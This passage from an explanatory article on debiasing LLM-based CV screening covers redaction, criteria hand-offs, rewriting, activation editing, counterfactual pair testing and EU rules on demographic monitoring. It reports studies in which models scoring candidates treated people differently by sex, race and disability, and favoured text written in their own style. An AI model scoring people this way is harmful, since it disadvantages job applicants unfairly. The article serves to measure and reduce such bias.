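A phone number should have no effect on scores, so most of the change from masking names is probably noise. Masking institutions changed scores more and did not add to the committee's reading. But the test was unlikely to reveal a drawback, because the institutions were fictional and candidates were judged suitable on publications, teaching and funding, not on where they had studied. A real committee might find that information useful, especially for new graduates. An employer can run the same check on past applications by scoring them with and without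 school names and counting how many of the people it interviewed drop off the shortlist when the names are removed.

The evidence on removing dates is better, at least with human recruiters. In the British field experiment, CVs that listed years in each job instead of dates got more callbacks. But employers can't tell how recent the experience is, since three years of Python could have ended last month or in 2012. If that matters, the collection stage can add a single fact, such as whether the candidate has used Python in the past three years. This reveals a little about age and career breaks, but much less than a full set of dates.

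An employer can also tell an LLM to remove proxies wherever they appear. Walia and colleagues did this with police reports, removing locations as well as the details that California requires prosecutors to hide. A second LLM checked the redacted reports and found that 3.3% still contained a detail the law requires hiding and 6.7% contained one from the wider set of proxies. Many of these were borderline. A statistical model could still predict race better than chance from the kinds of detail that such redaction leaves in.

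Deleting one clue can also leave another that reveals the same thing. In Mohammadi and colleagues' first set of CVs, the stronger candidates' CVs were longer, and sorting by length alone put the best 75 at the top. The team then generated a new set with a common length, but counting mentions of the conferences and journals in the job advert separated the candidates almost perfectly. Length and mentions were proxies for quality, not for a protected attribute, but the same problem can arise with sex. After deleting a clue to sex, an employer therefore has to measure again how well it can be inferred from the CVs.

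Removing evidence from a CV may make the remaining proxies more harmful. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models make hiring decisions about invented candidates in 177 occupations, with each candidate's sex, race and disability stated. When a profile contained no work experience, the models put women, Black candidates and disabled candidates at an extra disadvantage. The researchers traced this to alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. In those profiles, alignment lowered each group's relative hiring rate by about 5% to 7%. Passing on a CV without its job descriptions but with "women's college" could therefore be worse than passing on the full CV.

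### Passing on answers to the job's criteria

The employer can pass on only what the evaluator needs, instead of deciding what to delete. For An Pham, the invented data analyst, the hand-off might look like this.

| Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Five or more years as an analyst | Yes |
| Has used SQL in a paid job | Yes |
| Has used Python in a paid job | Yes |
| Degree in a quantitative subject | Yes |
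| Has improved a reporting process | Yes, cut monthly reporting from five days to two |

The mentions of her Vietnamese, school, daughter and career break are removed because no criterion covers them. Her best achievement remains, though it was lost when the extraction tool kept only job titles and skills.

Five yes-or-no answers allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the assessment stage receives at most five bits, however much the original CV reveals. But one bit is enough to record a person's sex, so protection depends on choosing criteria that men and women meet at similar rates, or that the job really requires.

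The drawback is that the ranking is coarse. If 400 people apply, 60 may meet all five criteria, and an employer with ten interview places then has to draw lots, add criteria or have someone read further. The method also moves the judgement to the stage that answers the questions. That stage still receives the CV, so redaction should come before it too. Since names affected the evaluative wording in Nghiem and colleagues' summaries more than they affected the facts, "has used SQL in a paid job" is a much safer question than "is a strong analyst".

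The closest test of lost accuracy is Lo and colleagues' comparison of their pipeline with and without its extractor, which found no consistent difference. But the extracted fields contained far more information than five answers would.

### Rewriting the CV in neutral words

A neutral rewrite keeps everything the candidate reported but changes the wording. Rules can make the simplest changes, such as merging masculine and feminine job titles, but in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* the remaining wording still revealed the candidate's sex in many German CVs. An LLM can reword every sentence.

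Walia and colleagues reject any output that differs too much from the original, but that safeguard can't work here because a rewrite changes almost every line. The employer would have to compare facts instead of characters. Nghiem and colleagues did something similar with their summaries, using software that estimates whether a source text supports a sentence. Support was high, but it fell from the first factual sentence to the third and varied more with the candidate's name in the later sentences. A full rewritten CV has many more sentences that could depart from the original.

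The rewriting model can also carry over gendered vocabulary from the original or add its own, as the summarisers in earlier experiments did. The model should at least not receive the candidate's name. Rewriting would put every CV in the same model's style, which could cancel the advantage that candidates get from writing with the LLM that evaluates them. No one has tested that, and none of the studies of rewriting measured whether evaluators choose worse candidates from the rewritten text.

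### Editing the model's internal representation

All these measures change what the model receives. Karvonen and Marks changed what it does with the input. An LLM represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates that list through a series of layers. Some directions in that space of numbers correspond to ideas, including race and sex. Their method, affine concept editing, finds such a direction and gives every candidate the same position along it. It takes four steps at each layer:

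1. Run the model on two sets of texts that signal different groups, for example White and Black applicants, and average the activations for each set. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that noisy numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u). The product m·u measures how far along u an activation lies.
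4. While the model processes a real CV, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose each CV is represented by only two numbers, the group averages are (6, 2) and (2, 2), and there is no scaling for spread. The groups differ only in the first number, so u is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 4. CVs at (7, 5) and (1, 5) both move to (4, 5), which leaves the second number, which might record experience, unchanged. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the position to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is a value that would plausibly occur in the model anyway.

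The researchers calculated the directions from invented scenarios, then applied them to real CVs with realistic company details, where gaps had reached almost 12 percentage points. After the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the instructions were to accept only the top 10% of applicants, and when the only clue to race was the college on the CV. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

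The researchers measured how much the edit reduced general performance using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Most of these losses are small, but MMLU doesn't test how well a model assesses job candidates. The study's prompts contained no detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. To make the edit, an employer also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out the commercial models most vendors use unless the developer makes the edit.

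Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got weaker results from a related method. They tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which used a short profile and a name to decide whether to admit a student or hire an applicant. They searched the activations for a larger region, rather than a single direction, in which swapping the values had the same effect as swapping the applicant's race. In Gemma, this region had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. They then replaced each applicant's values there with an average over all races.

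In hiring, Gemma accepted 69.5% of White applicants and 62% of Black applicants before the averaging, and 66% and 67.5% afterwards. The bias score, which measures how much decisions differ when the same profile carries names from four racial groups, fell by only 38%. A model can accept groups at similar rates on average while still giving different answers to the same person under different names. In admissions, the score fell by 57%. For Llama, the method worked in admissions but failed in hiring.

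Editing the region found for admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring by 63%. But when the profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same edit cut acceptances from about 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the race outright, the edit did no better than crudely averaging the whole layer. Staged pipelines turn free text into lists and fields, so an edit that works on whole CVs needs to be tested again on the extracted data.

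Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every word, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt, which may explain much of the difference. Neither result shows that the model has lost the information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits that switch a person's gender inside Llama-2-7B. A new classifier could recover the original gender 78.1% of the time before any edit, and 89% to 99% after the standard edits. The paper's own method cut this to 63.3%, but accuracy at recovering the person's profession fell by 6.7 points, from 56.2%. Switching gender is a different task from neutralising it, so the figures don't transfer directly. They suggest, though, that sex and occupation overlap inside the model much as they do on a real CV, and that removing more of one also removes some of the other.

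### Should the model recognise race at all?

The measures so far try to make the evaluator blind. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that blindness can itself cause bias. When explicit prompts asked Meta's aligned Llama 3 70B whether it agreed that, for example, black people are linked to revolvers, it showed bias in only 8% of its responses. When implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it gave "black" the negative word 91% of the time, compared with 64% before alignment and about 50% for an unbiased model.

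The researchers examined the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that the aligned version represented the ambiguous words as colours. Their explanation is that alignment trains a model to avoid stereotypes when it represents the subject as race, but otherwise leaves the associations from its training text unsuppressed. They therefore fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%.

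The 54.9% reduction often quoted from the paper is a fall in percentage points on a word-pairing test, and the score ended slightly on the other side of 50%. After fine-tuning changed all the layers, the model also failed to give a clear answer to 16.8% of prompts in a separate bias test, up from 0.7%. Changing only the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

The best argument for awareness in hiring is that an anonymised CV still contains many ambiguous clues, such as a Buddhist temple or a turn of phrase. A model that doesn't connect these clues with ethnicity may still score the CV lower because of associations it learned from text, and its training against discrimination won't take effect. If the model recognised the clues, that training might at least work. Similarly, the French recruiters made allowances for interrupted careers only when they could see the candidate's background.

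The best argument for hiding a candidate's group is that models aren't neutral when they know it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where every profile stated the person's group, aligned models chose women 13% more often than identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Across ten pairs of models compared before and after alignment, the training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disability penalty. In the one model family with open training data, the safety examples discussed the treatment of disabled people less than that of women or racial minorities. If a model's awareness of bias depends on what its training data covered, it won't protect every group equally.

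That comparison somewhat favours the earlier models, because they barely responded to qualifications either. Alignment increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, so some of the greater sensitivity to sex and race came with greater sensitivity to the CV as a whole.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advert can set off these effects. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while references to cultural fit led others to mark them down. The effects depended on the candidate's group being stated explicitly, which supports withholding that information. The finding also suggests editing the advert before a model reads it, which would take little effort.

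In the word-pairing test, recognising race triggers a trained response that counteracts a negative association. A hiring prompt may have little negative association to counteract, so the same response can create a preference instead. This could explain why Karvonen and Marks reduce bias by removing the recognition of race, while Sun and colleagues reduce it by increasing that recognition.

For an evaluator that scores CVs, the case for blindness is currently stronger, because its evidence comes from hiring decisions, while the evidence for awareness comes from word games. The case for awareness would be stronger if someone showed that models penalise subtle ethnic clues more than explicit ones in real scoring. Chen and Xiao came closest to testing this, using CVs with clues at three levels of strength, and detected no effect on scores.

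### Running pairs through every stage

A blind evaluator can't report its own bias, and models' stated reasons don't reveal it either, so the employer has to test for it by comparing outputs. The employer can do this at each stage of a pipeline with counterfactual pairs. The tester copies An Pham's CV, changes one detail, such as the girls' school, and runs both versions through that stage.

| Stage | What to compare |
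|---|---|
| Redaction | Any part of the changed detail that survives |
| Hand-off | The two texts, character by character |
| Scoring | Average scores over repeated runs |
| Shortlist | Pairs in which only one copy passes |

If the two hand-offs match exactly and the evaluator receives nothing else, the tester can stop there. If they differ, the tester can see which stage let the detail through. Repeated runs of the same copy show how much the model's output varies anyway, and only variation beyond that level counts as an effect of the detail.

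Testing only the final scores can miss a fault in one stage of the pipeline. Mohammadi and colleagues generated the CVs they used to check their redaction software, so they knew where every identifier was. The software removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers, and it missed any name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing the middle-initial fault raised the share of surnames removed from 92.3% to 96.6%. Swapping names changed scores by less than a point, so the scores would not have revealed the fault. The researchers warn that both the redaction check and the score test need repeating if the developers replace the scoring model.

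At the shortlist, only pairs in which one copy passes and the other fails provide evidence of a sex difference. Suppose that in a test of 400 pairs, only the man's copy passes in 20 and only the woman's in 10. The gap is 10 out of 400, or 2.5 percentage points. If sex made no difference, either copy would be equally likely to be the one that passed, and a division at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. With 1,600 pairs and a division of 80 to 40, the gap would be the same, but a division at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A small test can therefore fail to detect a biased tool.

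Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, developed a method for testing candidate-matching systems that generates test CVs automatically. One LLM stage writes neutral CVs and another adds a single signal of sex, age, place, language or disability. They include unqualified as well as qualified candidates, to detect tools that wrongly promote someone. They also recommend writing the CVs with one family of models and scoring them with another, so that a model's tendency to favour its own writing doesn't distort the result.

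Their trial run used 100 base candidates, ten versions of each and nine measures of fairness. Scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance for every version, but the measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of the ranking's quality gave borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral version, which contained no signal, so it can't have been evidence of bias. With 90 results, some false alarms are likely, and the team corrects for that. An employer is better off choosing the measure that matches its own decision, such as splits at its actual cut-off, before running the test.

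### Keeping demographic data where the evaluator can't read it

Testing with paired CVs covers only the details the tester thought to change. To find out whether groups of real applicants pass at different rates, the employer needs their sex, ethnicity and age, which the pipeline hides. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that this monitoring has to happen outside the scoring pipeline, on the committee's side, using the exported ranking.

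The application form can give a candidate's monitoring answers and CV the same random code, then send the answers to a separate store and the CV down the pipeline. The account that runs the evaluator has no permission to open the store. After shortlisting, an audit program uses the codes to match answers to outcomes and reports only group totals, leaving out groups so small that a total would identify someone. Recruiters shouldn't have access to the store either, or the information can return to the pipeline through a search filter. The weak point is that many applicants leave the monitoring questions blank, as most did in the pymetrics data.

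European law long made such a store risky. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, replaced a narrower exception with Article 4a. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers using these tools may do so too if the bias is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or other serious harm. The article expressly does not require them to look for bias.

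All the conditions apply together. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the task. The holder must pseudonymise the data, control and document access to them, not share them with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. The law firm DLA Piper, in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expects the article to offer a clearer route to testing recruitment tools for discriminatory outcomes.

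Two of the conditions will affect how employers test. Synthetic data must be tried first, so an employer should run counterfactual pairs before asking for anyone's ethnicity. It can then argue that pairs can't measure real selection rates. No other party may have access to the ethnicity data, so the employer can't simply send them to the vendor. Instead, the vendor can send scores labelled with the random codes, and the employer can calculate the ratios itself.

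The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Article 4a is in the Act's opening chapter, which already applies, so companies appear able to rely on it now. The duties on high-risk recruitment systems, including the provider's duty to examine its data for bias, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A tool already on the market by then falls under those duties only if its design later changes significantly. Tools meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.
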